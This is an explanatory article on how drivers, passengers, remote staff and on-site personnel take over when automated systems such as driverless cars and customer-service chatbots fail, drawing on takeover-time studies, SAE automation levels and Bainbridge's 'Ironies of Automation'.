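# Human fallback and help when automated systems fail: drivers, passengers, remote staff and service personnel

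## What happens when an automated system cannot go on, and who can step in?

An automated system is a machine or program that does a task people used to do, such as driving a car or answering a customer's questions. No such system can handle every situation. When it cannot continue, something or someone has to act in its place, which engineers call the fallback. Sometimes the system provides its own fallback, such as pulling the car over. Often the fallback is a person, such as the driver, a remote employee looking through the car's cameras, a mechanic, or a clerk who takes over when a chatbot gets stuck. Designers have to decide whom to call, what to show them and how long to give them. Even when a person is available, they may make a mistake.

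On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. State law required traffic to wait. An empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without hitting anyone. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

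Waymo had already issued a recall in December 2025 to update its software, because its cars could pass school buses after first slowing or stopping. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator began reviewing whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. In Austin, at least, the car stopped and asked a person, who gave the wrong answer.

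Less is usually at stake when automated customer service fails. Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and a traveller asks its chatbot to move her, her son and her son's wheelchair to the next one. The chatbot can rebook seats but can't rebook a wheelchair. It offers the same menu three times and closes the chat. The employee she finally reaches by phone can't see what she typed, so the traveller has to start again while the next flight fills up.

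### What the system can do

The mildest response to trouble is to try again or carry on by other means. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the source of most of the car industry's terms for driving automation, describes a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the software can steer by a digital map or follow the car in front. If they stay hidden for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat. A chatbot tries again when it asks a customer to rephrase a question.

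A system can also keep going with reduced abilities. A car with a faulty part may limit its speed and steering, which engineers call limp-home mode, and a chatbot that has lost its link to the booking records may still give general information. If reduced operation is not enough, the system can stop. For a vehicle, the goal is a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The chatbot's nearest equivalent is to leave the booking unchanged instead of guessing.

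The remaining responses involve a person. The system can request information and continue the task, or hand the task over completely. SAE International's example of the first is remote assistance for a car that has stopped for a large object in its lane. A remote worker sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car it can drive over it. In a complete handover, the person takes over the driving or, in customer service, the conversation.

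These responses can be combined (the Austin car stopped and then asked), and the right combination depends mostly on the consequences of stopping and how quickly things go wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) worked through the options in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. An aircraft cannot shut down in the air, so someone or something must stabilise it. A person can do this if the process can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If the failure takes only seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A chatbot can nearly always stop without serious harm. Cars are harder because they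 can brake to a halt almost anywhere, but the halt may itself be dangerous.

### Who has to act: the levels of driving automation

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. Much of the detail concerns engineering, but the levels also settle who must provide the fallback.

At levels 0 to 2, the driver must step in when the automation cannot go on. A level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At level 3, an automated driving system does all the driving within its operating conditions, which are the roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. The person in the driver's seat may do other things but must stay able to respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume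 driving. At levels 4 and 5, the system itself must be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Unlike level 4, level 5 has no restricted operating conditions.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the September revision of J3016, summarises Level 4 as automated driving "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". A car that has parked itself safely on the shoulder meets this description, though its passengers may still be stranded. Remote staff can help in this situation. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as help to continue the trip and to support safety and comfort, and excludes the fallback from that definition.

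Sources disagree about how good the stop has to be. SAE International lets a level 4 system count a halt in its current path as a minimal risk condition. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that this makes the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, then any system that reliably brakes to a halt achieves it, and a level 3 feature that stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond would count as level 4. The post proposes judging the stop against what a fully working driving system could achieve, given the state of the road and of the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane may well meet this standard, since no system could get the car to the shoulder. But if a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, and the car stops in the lane because its software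 can no longer find a clear path to the shoulder, the system fails the standard even though it may have done the best it could.

The objection seems right, though the post concedes that nobody can say exactly where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could arguably belong to either. The wording is also changing elsewhere. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for such systems in June. A drafting change from May, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

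The levels describe what a design expects people to do, regardless of what they actually do. In SAE International's terms, a driver who ignores the road while cruise control manages the speed is still the driver. The chair of the SAE committee told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there are "no in-betweens" among the roles. Drivers don't always see their role this way. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) cite research in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no level 3 car had reached the European market. They also criticise the levels for covering too little of how people and machines work together.

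### Who can help

SAE International's list of users does not include people who come to a stuck car, such as a roadside crew or the police. In practice, five groups can help, and they differ a good deal in what they can see and do.

The driver is physically the best placed to step in, with a direct view of the road, the feel of the car and controls that respond immediately, but may not be paying attention. SAE International expects a level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after a takeover request. In his critical essay *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, accepts that the often-quoted ten seconds may be enough on an empty, straight highway. He roughly estimates that a driver called into a chaotic situation might need 45 seconds or a minute.

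A passenger sees much the same street as a driver but can do far less in response. Passengers by definition have no role in operating the vehicle, and someone in the driver's seat of a level 4 car is a passenger while the system is engaged. Designers may allow that person to take over, or may prevent it to reduce the risk of a crash. In a car with no steering wheel or pedals, the passenger may be able to change the destination, call the company or get out. The passenger does not have to do any of this within a set time, because safety at level 4 cannot depend on the passenger acting.

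Remote workers see only what the vehicle's sensors send them. According to Koopman, they lose, among other things, the direction of sounds, the bumps and shakes of the car, and a decent picture at night. Their control over the vehicle depends on the job. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from an industry consortium, limits remote assistance to guidance and suggestions, without direct control. In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes in real time, so a delayed or broken connection is itself a danger. Neither job requires anyone to travel to the vehicle. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives this as a main attraction, since it spares the operator the cost and delay of sending someone out. The remote worker still needs time to understand a scene they have only just joined.

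Staff on the spot can walk round the car, talk to the people near it and, if it has manual controls, drive it away. An attendant already on board can start at once, but a roadside crew has to get through traffic, which may take very long if the stuck car is causing the congestion. Airport desk clerks have a similar advantage in customer service because they can see, for example, that a passenger is using a wheelchair.

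Police officers, firefighters and paramedics do not work for the operator. They deal with a driverless car because it is in their way or someone is hurt, and they arrive when their other calls permit. They can see the whole scene and can close a road, but they may have no way to move the car. SAE International gives the example of an officer announcing over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, and treats the announcement as another condition for the driving system to sense. The officer can therefore direct the car this way only if its software recognises the instruction. Several people may also help in turn. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

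Customer service usually involves fewer people. The customer knows the problem but needs an employee to change the records, and that employee may know nothing about what went wrong.

### Overruling a system and rescuing one

People step in either to rescue a system that has reached its limit or to overrule one that is working as its makers intended. In a rescue, the system alerts someone, and its designers must make the alert unmistakable, leave enough time to respond, and show the helper what they need to know. Someone who overrules a system wants a different result, such as a bigger gap to the car in front or a refund that a chatbot's rules don't allow. The software has registered no fault, so it gives no alert. The control must therefore always be within reach and work immediately. SAE International specifies that level 1 and 2 features switch off as soon as the driver requests it.

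An override also needs protection against misuse, since people overrule systems that are working properly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She connected this with how much their skill mattered to them. An easy override would have made it simpler for those operators to take over, but it would not have prepared them for a real breakdown.

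The most dangerous failures are those the software does not detect, because it sends no request for help and a person waiting for one does nothing. Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen this way, and mentions two companies whose cars drove into freshly poured concrete. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants, where automatic controls compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until it is beyond control. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

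### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued more broadly that automation tends to weaken the skills of the people it depends on when it fails. Designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including emergencies, but lose the routine work that used to prepare them.

Operators who watch an automated system instead of running it lose physical skill, so a once expert operator may overcorrect after months at a screen and make the process swing back and forth. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need time to learn what the process is currently doing. In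 manual plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who must take over suddenly has to act on very little information.

Telling people to keep watching does not help much either. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. The person who takes over does so when something is already wrong, and so needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge's last irony is therefore that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

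Her remedies included a period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and training in general strategies, because operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults.

The paper is five pages long and reports no original experiment. It draws on studies of plant operators and pilots, who are trained professionals, and a commuter in a level 3 car or a call centre employee may behave differently. The argument can still be tested. If it is right, people who have stopped driving should take over later and less well than people who never stopped, and practice should narrow the gap. If drivers who had been watching a film took over as well as drivers who had been watching the road, that would be strong evidence against it.

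The prediction for remote staff is more mixed. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay experienced, and a remote worker who answers requests from a whole fleet gets plenty of practice. However, that worker has not followed each car's trip before being asked to help. Bainbridge also thought that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", so help for a parked car or a waiting customer should go better than a takeover at speed. Even so, the car in Austin received the wrong answer while it was standing still.

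## Can a driver who has stopped watching the road take over in time?

Drivers can usually take over in time if they are awake and the car gives them enough notice. In experiments, most people switch off the automation within about five seconds of a takeover request, but they need longer to understand the traffic around them. A few drivers are far slower than the rest.

### From the alert to a stable car

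A driver who has been reading has to notice the request to take over, look up, make sense of the scene, decide whether to brake or steer, get their hands and feet to the controls, act, and keep correcting until the car is stable. These steps overlap, and people don't all take them in the same order.

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, timed how people took back control of a car on a Swedish test track. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car, so the participants believed it was driving itself. After a tone and a message, they had six seconds to switch the automation off by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel. On average, the 33 people who received a request looked at the instrument display after 0.8 seconds, had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds and first looked at the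 road ahead after about three seconds. They switched the automation off after 4.4 to 5 seconds. Most glanced at the road before doing so, but six apparently did not. One of the slowest was a woman who had a phone and a notebook with her and both feet up on the seat.

A driver with a hand on the wheel may therefore know very little about the traffic. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, used a similar car on public roads around Gothenburg and coded where 30 people were looking every tenth of a second. The participants watched the road about 75% of the time when driving manually and about 41% with the automation on. One second after a takeover request, only 8% of glances were on the road, because the message had drawn people's eyes to the display. Attention to the road took 15 seconds to return to its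 normal level, and the participants were already driving for much of that time.

None of them faced an emergency, and someone who sees brake lights may well look up sooner. But understanding the road takes longer than looking at it, so 15 seconds may be too short in complicated traffic.

Stabilising the car takes time as well. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of real drivers taking over from level 2 assistance. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle in front when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds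 after the switch-off.

Early braking may not be enough to gain time. If the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c* and the driver slows at a rate *b* relative to the car in front, the time to collision changes at a rate of −1 + *sb*/*c*². The time keeps falling unless *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. With a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second, the driver has three seconds left and must slow by more than 3.3 metres per second every second to gain any time.

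Part of Wang and Zhou's result is unsurprising, since drivers tend to step in when a gap is closing. But these were level 2 drivers, who should have been watching the road all along. A level 3 driver who had been watching a film would be less ready to take over.

Researchers do not agree on how to score a takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found 38 indicators, including sideways acceleration, steering angle and heart rate. These indicators can conflict. For example, braking abruptly may keep the time to collision long but frighten the driver, and it also endangers whoever is behind. Liang and colleagues recommend combining measures of the car's movement with measures of the driver's experience.

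### What makes people faster or slower

Most of the research measures only takeover time, the time from the request or critical event until the person acts on the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It includes 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. That standard deviation describes how much the experiments differed from each other, so a designer would be mistaken to use it as a measure of how much individual drivers differ.

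Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. These comparisons give the best evidence of cause and effect, but each drew on only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with all the average takeover times. This analysis used far more data, but other differences between the studies could distort the result. For example, experiments in expensive simulators tended to have older participants. Finally, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that uses both kinds of comparison and allows for takeovers being generally faster in some studies than in others.

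The within-study comparisons gave these average effects:

- A long time budget instead of a short one added 1.35 seconds. The time budget is the time between the request and the point at which the driver must be in control.
- Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds.
- A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds.
- People were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over.
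- Giving a takeover request, instead of leaving drivers to notice the problem, saved 0.58 seconds.
- A sound or a vibration saved 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual alert, though five studies at most support each of these figures.

The mixed-effects model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, so its effects multiply. For example, the coefficient for holding a device is 0.231, and e^0.231 is about 1.26, so takeovers take about 26% longer. In the baseline case, a level 3 driver with a visual task but free hands hears an alert in an urgent situation, with no other traffic to consider. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' estimates when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

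| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Device in the hand | 2.71 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| No sound in the alert | 2.66 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |
| Level 2 instead of level 3 | 1.62 s |

Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time, probably because drivers use the time they have. With no danger in sight, they check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A driver may therefore take over slowly out of care, or quickly because little time is left. This may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even when experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

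A later meta-analysis of 51 studies also found that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time to do so, but it contradicted Zhang and colleagues on two other points. Takeover times were about 37% longer when requests were urgent, and shorter in heavier traffic. Studies define urgency differently and often change several things at once, so both results are uncertain. The meta-analysis also linked shorter takeover times to harder acceleration, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes. Designers who only try to make drivers react faster may therefore make takeovers worse.

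The evidence that occupied hands delay a takeover looks firmer. In *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, Shi and Bengler (2022) looked only at level 3 automation and found that having to put something down lengthened takeovers by 0.63 standard deviations, about twice the effect of a visual task (0.33). A film on a fixed screen should therefore delay a driver less than the same film on a handheld phone. Zhang and colleagues advise against permitting handheld tasks where a takeover could be urgent.

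The benefit of practice fits Bainbridge's prediction that people take over better when they do it often. But the benefit comes mostly from a second attempt in the same experiment, and it may not last until a takeover request three months later.

### How much notice is enough?

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues report doubts about this figure, because drivers given seven seconds had a poor grasp of the situation. Recommendations from the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different scenarios and partly because they had different goals. Some wanted to prevent crashes, others also wanted an efficient handover, and in one study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

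Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget by adding a buffer, in which the driver can act properly, to the predicted takeover time. The observed takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, and subtracting them from the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. On this estimate, most of the time a driver needs comes after the takeover, the moment that most studies measure.

Drivers who get more warning use only a little of the extra time. According to a review by McDonald and colleagues, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, each additional second of notice lengthens the takeover by about 0.27 seconds, which leaves nearly three quarters of that second as a margin.

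The test-track experiment supports this. After participants had driven for half an hour, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car three seconds ahead. One group had received a takeover request 9 seconds before reaching the balloon car, and another 18 seconds before. A third group had been driving with adaptive cruise control, which manages only the speed. Drivers with 18 seconds' notice switched off the automation only about 0.6 seconds later on average than those with 9, and the data are compatible with no delay. Everyone avoided the obstacle, but the 9-second group swerved about 1.6 times as hard as the 18-second group. The 18-second group also swerved less than the adaptive cruise control group, who had been steering the whole time. Enough warning can therefore remove the disadvantage of having stopped driving, at least when a single obstacle lies ahead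 on a quiet track.

Liang and colleagues think drivers can be given too much notice. They expect results to improve as the time budget grows, and then to decline slowly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they present the curve as a sketch and call for experiments to establish its shape, and nobody knows where the decline begins. They would like cars to predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the budget to match.

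However, a car can warn the driver only once it has detected a problem. Motorway exits and tunnels are on the map, so the car can request a takeover minutes ahead. Its sensors may detect a mattress on the road only a few seconds before the car reaches it, and then no calculation about the driver will help. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensors with a longer range and communication between vehicles. When a hazard still appears suddenly, the car has to brake or steer by itself.

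### Why the average is the wrong target

At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres every second, or 361 metres in 10 seconds. Suppose that drivers' takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that they are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The mean and standard deviation are illustrative, but the latter falls within the range of 0.8 to 1.84 seconds among drivers in the experiments Liang and colleagues list. A lognormal distribution has the shape researchers usually find, with most drivers bunched together and a long tail of slow ones.

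For a lognormal distribution, the variance of the logarithm is ln(1 + 1.5²/3²) = 0.223, so the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.472 and a mean of ln 3 − 0.223/2 = 0.987. The logarithm of a 7-second limit is (ln 7 − 0.987)/0.472 = 2.03 standard deviations above that mean, and about 2% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for drivers holding a device, assuming the device makes everyone 26% slower.

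| Time since the request | Distance at 130 km/h | Drivers who have not yet acted | The same, with a device in the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 108 m | 41% | 60% |
| 5 s | 181 m | 9% | 20% |
| 7 s | 253 m | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 0.27% | 1.1% |
| 15 s | 542 m | 0.01% | 0.08% |

If engineers designed for the average driver and allowed 3 seconds, about four in ten drivers would respond too late. With a limit of 10 seconds, 0.27% of responses would still be late, or 2,700 in every million requests. The device adds less than a second to the average response time but makes four times as many people miss the 10-second limit.

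A driver who responds to a takeover request can still crash. If a car travelling at 130 km/h issues the request 361 metres from a stationary lorry and keeps its speed until the driver responds, a driver who acts after 7 seconds has 108 metres left. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 82 metres. Firm braking at 5 m/s² would need 130 metres, so the car would hit the lorry at over 50 km/h. The driver would have more room if the car began to slow down when it issued the request.

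The real tail of the takeover-time distribution may be worse than the calculated one, because some people in the experiments never reacted. Zhang and colleagues point out that these people have no takeover time and so drop out of the average. The distribution also does not cover sleeping drivers. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget, because these extreme cases may be the ones that cause accidents.

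### Alerts and driver monitoring

A driver who is looking elsewhere can miss a light or a message on a screen, so an alert needs sound or vibration. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.88 seconds when the seat or wheel also vibrated. Further refinements make less difference. Adding a sound to the visual alert and vibration did not speed up responses in that experiment. Alerts that indicate the direction of the hazard did not shorten takeover times in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, though they may still help people respond correctly.

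The display in the Gothenburg study used a shrinking red bar to show people how long they had left, and three quarters of the requests led to at least two glances at the display within six seconds. A designer could cheaply improve this by putting the information nearer the driver's line of sight or having it spoken aloud, so that people can look at the road instead.

Staged alerts give an early, calm notice and follow it with an urgent one if the driver does not respond. They suit limits that the car can foresee. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, tried orange and red requests on eight Dutch driving assessors in real traffic jams. For a tunnel, the orange request came first and the red one followed if needed. The assessors wanted to know why the system was asking, and they generally kept watching the traffic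 even when they did not have to. But they were experts, and an experimenter sat beside them prompting them to think aloud, which would keep most people alert. The study did not compare staged requests with single ones. Some designers are also trying other senses. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) is about when to give drivers reminders that combine smell and sound.

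Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away from the road but not to sleep. Zhang and colleagues found that people whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert people without a task, but this result also rests on five studies at most. Closed eyes can mean anything from a short rest to real sleep, so we can't conclude from this figure that someone in deep sleep would need only a second more.

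The car therefore has to monitor the driver. A camera can detect closed eyes, a turned head or a phone, and the system can then wake the driver, request a takeover earlier or start to slow down. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) found that where drivers were looking when the request came was more strongly associated with their response than practice was. It is less clear whether the technology is ready. Liang and colleagues describe signals of visual attention as ready for use, but in their comparison table they rate them as "emerging" and warn that poor light or an obstructed view can make the cameras fail.

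A camera also cannot detect what a driver believes. The test-track study partly repeated an experiment by Victor and colleagues, in which people supervised a nearly perfect level 2 system for 30 minutes before meeting the same kind of obstacle. The car gave no warning, and about a third of them hit the obstacle. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They did not know, or realised too late, that they had to do anything.

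### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all these figures come from driving simulators. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues gathered used a real car. Simulators let researchers safely repeat exactly the same dangerous scene, but they differ from a commute in several ways.

The experiments make drivers look better at taking over than they would be in daily use. Participants know that something is going to happen, whereas a commuter may have had no request for weeks. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, often with repeated takeovers, and people who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster. The sessions are also too short to show how people respond once they trust the car and are used to answering emails while it drives.

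The lack of danger in a simulator may instead slow participants down, since a crash can't hurt them. Takeovers on real roads do tend to be faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average that Zhang and colleagues found. The situations and drivers also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the simulator alone. The direction of an effect found in a simulator, such as phone use delaying a takeover, is more likely to hold on the road than its exact size.

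The Swedish road studies address some of these objections. In the 2023 analysis, all 30 participants switched the automation off in real traffic within ten seconds. But they worked for Volvo, had practised beforehand, and drove for only four to six minutes before each takeover request. A sample of 30 is also too small to reliably reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand takeovers.

There is little evidence from level 3 cars that the public can buy. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) put people in a Mercedes EQS with the company's level 3 system, Drive Pilot, on a German motorway, but it studied whether they trusted and accepted the system. The best evidence would be records of takeover requests to ordinary owners after months of use, including requests that nobody answered. Carmakers could collect these records, though there will be less to record with fewer such cars on sale.

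### The case for level 3 and the case for skipping it

Unlike level 2, level 3 gives drivers back some of their time. It also makes the division of work clearer. In the test-track study, the drivers who received a takeover request understood that they now had to deal with whatever came, unlike the third of drivers who crashed while supervising level 2. If people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, it may be safer to let them stop watching and alert them properly when they have to take over. Markus Schäfer, then Mercedes's technology chief, made an engineering argument for level 3 in Popular Science's *This new Mercedes self-driving system lets you take your eyes off*, calling it the "main wall" a company had to break through to reach level 4.

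One argument against level 3 is that it still depends on the driver at the worst moment. Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, told Good Morning America that he was sceptical of giving such cars to American drivers because "a lot can happen in 10 seconds". Drive Pilot gave drivers 10 seconds to respond, the minimum under UN rules before an automatic stop. If the driver did not respond, it braked to a standstill with its hazard lights on, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Stopping like this is tolerable in a traffic jam but dangerous in fast traffic. Skipping to level 4 avoids the problem, but carmakers then have to build a fallback that works without the driver.

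BMW postponed level 3 in 2021 because of safety worries (Fortune, 2021). It later launched the system and then dropped it, and the stated reasons for dropping it were commercial. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes a €6,000 option that worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Its level 2 replacement costs €1,450 and allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h while the driver watches the road. S&P Global (2026) adds that the old system regularly switched itself off, which disappointed customers. Mercedes has paused Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany. According to WardsAuto, the company is now working on a level 3 system for about 130 km/h and a level 4 robotaxi.

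These decisions put more people back in the role of supervisor, at higher speeds, and the level 2 crashes on the test track are a reason to worry about that. The decisions do not show that drivers failed to take over. On present evidence, level 3 is easiest to defend in slow motorway traffic, where the car can predict many of its limits and travels only 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h. Carmakers have found that version hard to sell. Mercedes's planned faster version would travel 361 metres in the same time, so it would need to detect problems much further ahead and handle more emergencies without the driver.

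## How should drivers be able to overrule an assistance system, and do they use that power well?

Drivers need to be able to overrule an assistance system immediately, because it can be wrong and they are still the ones driving. They don't always use this power well. In trials of speed limiters, many people used the override just to drive faster, and those most inclined to speed tended to use it most. The limiters still reduced speeding overall.

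### Ways to overrule the car

The brake is the most familiar override. Pressing it normally cancels cruise control until the driver switches it on again. Pressing the accelerator during cruise control speeds the car up, but it returns to its set speed when the driver lets go. Pressing the accelerator a little harder doesn't override a speed limiter, so some designs let the driver go faster by pushing the pedal right down. A driver can also steer against the system, cancel it with a button, or switch it off in the settings.

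These methods differ mainly in how long the override lasts. *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) describes British test cars with a speed limiter that came back on when the driver slowed below the limit, entered a road with a different limit or pressed a second button. Some Mazdas have a button that suspends lane assistance until the driver next starts the car (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024, *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*). A change in the settings menu lasts until someone reverses it.

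A short override suits a single hazard or a single mistake by the system. Switching the system off permanently also removes its help from every later trip, so designers need a reason to offer that option. For example, Cox and colleagues report that most newer cars from the manufacturers they studied do not let drivers disable automatic emergency braking, but Ford's F-150 pickup does, because owners may attach equipment such as a snow plough to the front.

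### How hard should the driver have to turn the wheel?

Steering is the hardest override to design, because the driver's hands may already be on the wheel and the car has to distinguish a deliberate movement from a knock. It can do this by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering column, which is the force on the rim multiplied by the distance from the centre of the wheel. For example, a hand resting on one side of the wheel, 19 cm from the centre, with a force of 5 newtons (about the weight of half a litre of water) produces a torque of 5 × 0.19 = 0.95 newton metres. A driver who pulls with 30 newtons to avoid a cyclist produces 5.7 newton metres. These forces are illustrative, but the designer has to set the threshold somewhere between a resting hand and an urgent swerve.

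With a threshold of 1 newton metre, a knee bumping the wheel or a pothole could switch off the steering assistance. If this happened in a bend, the car would start to run wide while the driver believed the system was still steering. With a threshold of 6 newton metres, the driver avoiding the cyclist would not be pulling hard enough to override the system, and someone with weak hands might never manage it. A high threshold is also dangerous because the driver is still pulling hard when the motor suddenly gives way, so the car may swerve further than they intended.

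The software can also measure how long the force lasts. Ignoring anything shorter than 0.3 seconds would filter out many jolts, but at 130 km/h the car would travel 11 metres before it responded. One compromise is to respond at once to a strong pull, and to a gentle pull only if it continues.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by making the motor too weak to overpower the person. Carsten and colleagues fitted a motorcycle with a speed limiter that could hold the throttle in place but could not close it against the rider's hand. It closed the throttle only when the rider relaxed their grip, for example to change gear, which reduced the risk of an unexpected loss of power.

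### Switching off or sharing control

Some systems stop steering as soon as the driver does more than nudge the wheel. Others keep helping while the driver moves the car within its lane, which engineers call shared control or cooperative steering.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared the two designs in an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used level 2 systems. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when a driver gently steers from one side of the lane to the other. Tesla's Autopilot stops steering until the driver reactivates it. General Motors' Super Cruise also stops but can resume by itself, sometimes after a delay, once the driver has returned to the centre of the lane and stopped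 steering.

The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position. In one, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in another the trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of the shared-control systems were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would pass the trailer hands-free when it was steady, and 48% less likely when it had been weaving. They were also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer away from it. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about driving hands-free.

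Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time. This is plausible, and hands-free capability is less likely to explain the difference because each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not. But drivers who prefer to do less of the driving may have chosen different cars. The survey also recorded what owners said they would do, which may not match what they do beside a real trailer. In an older IIHS survey that points the same way, Autopilot and Super Cruise users were more likely than ProPILOT users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, according to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*.

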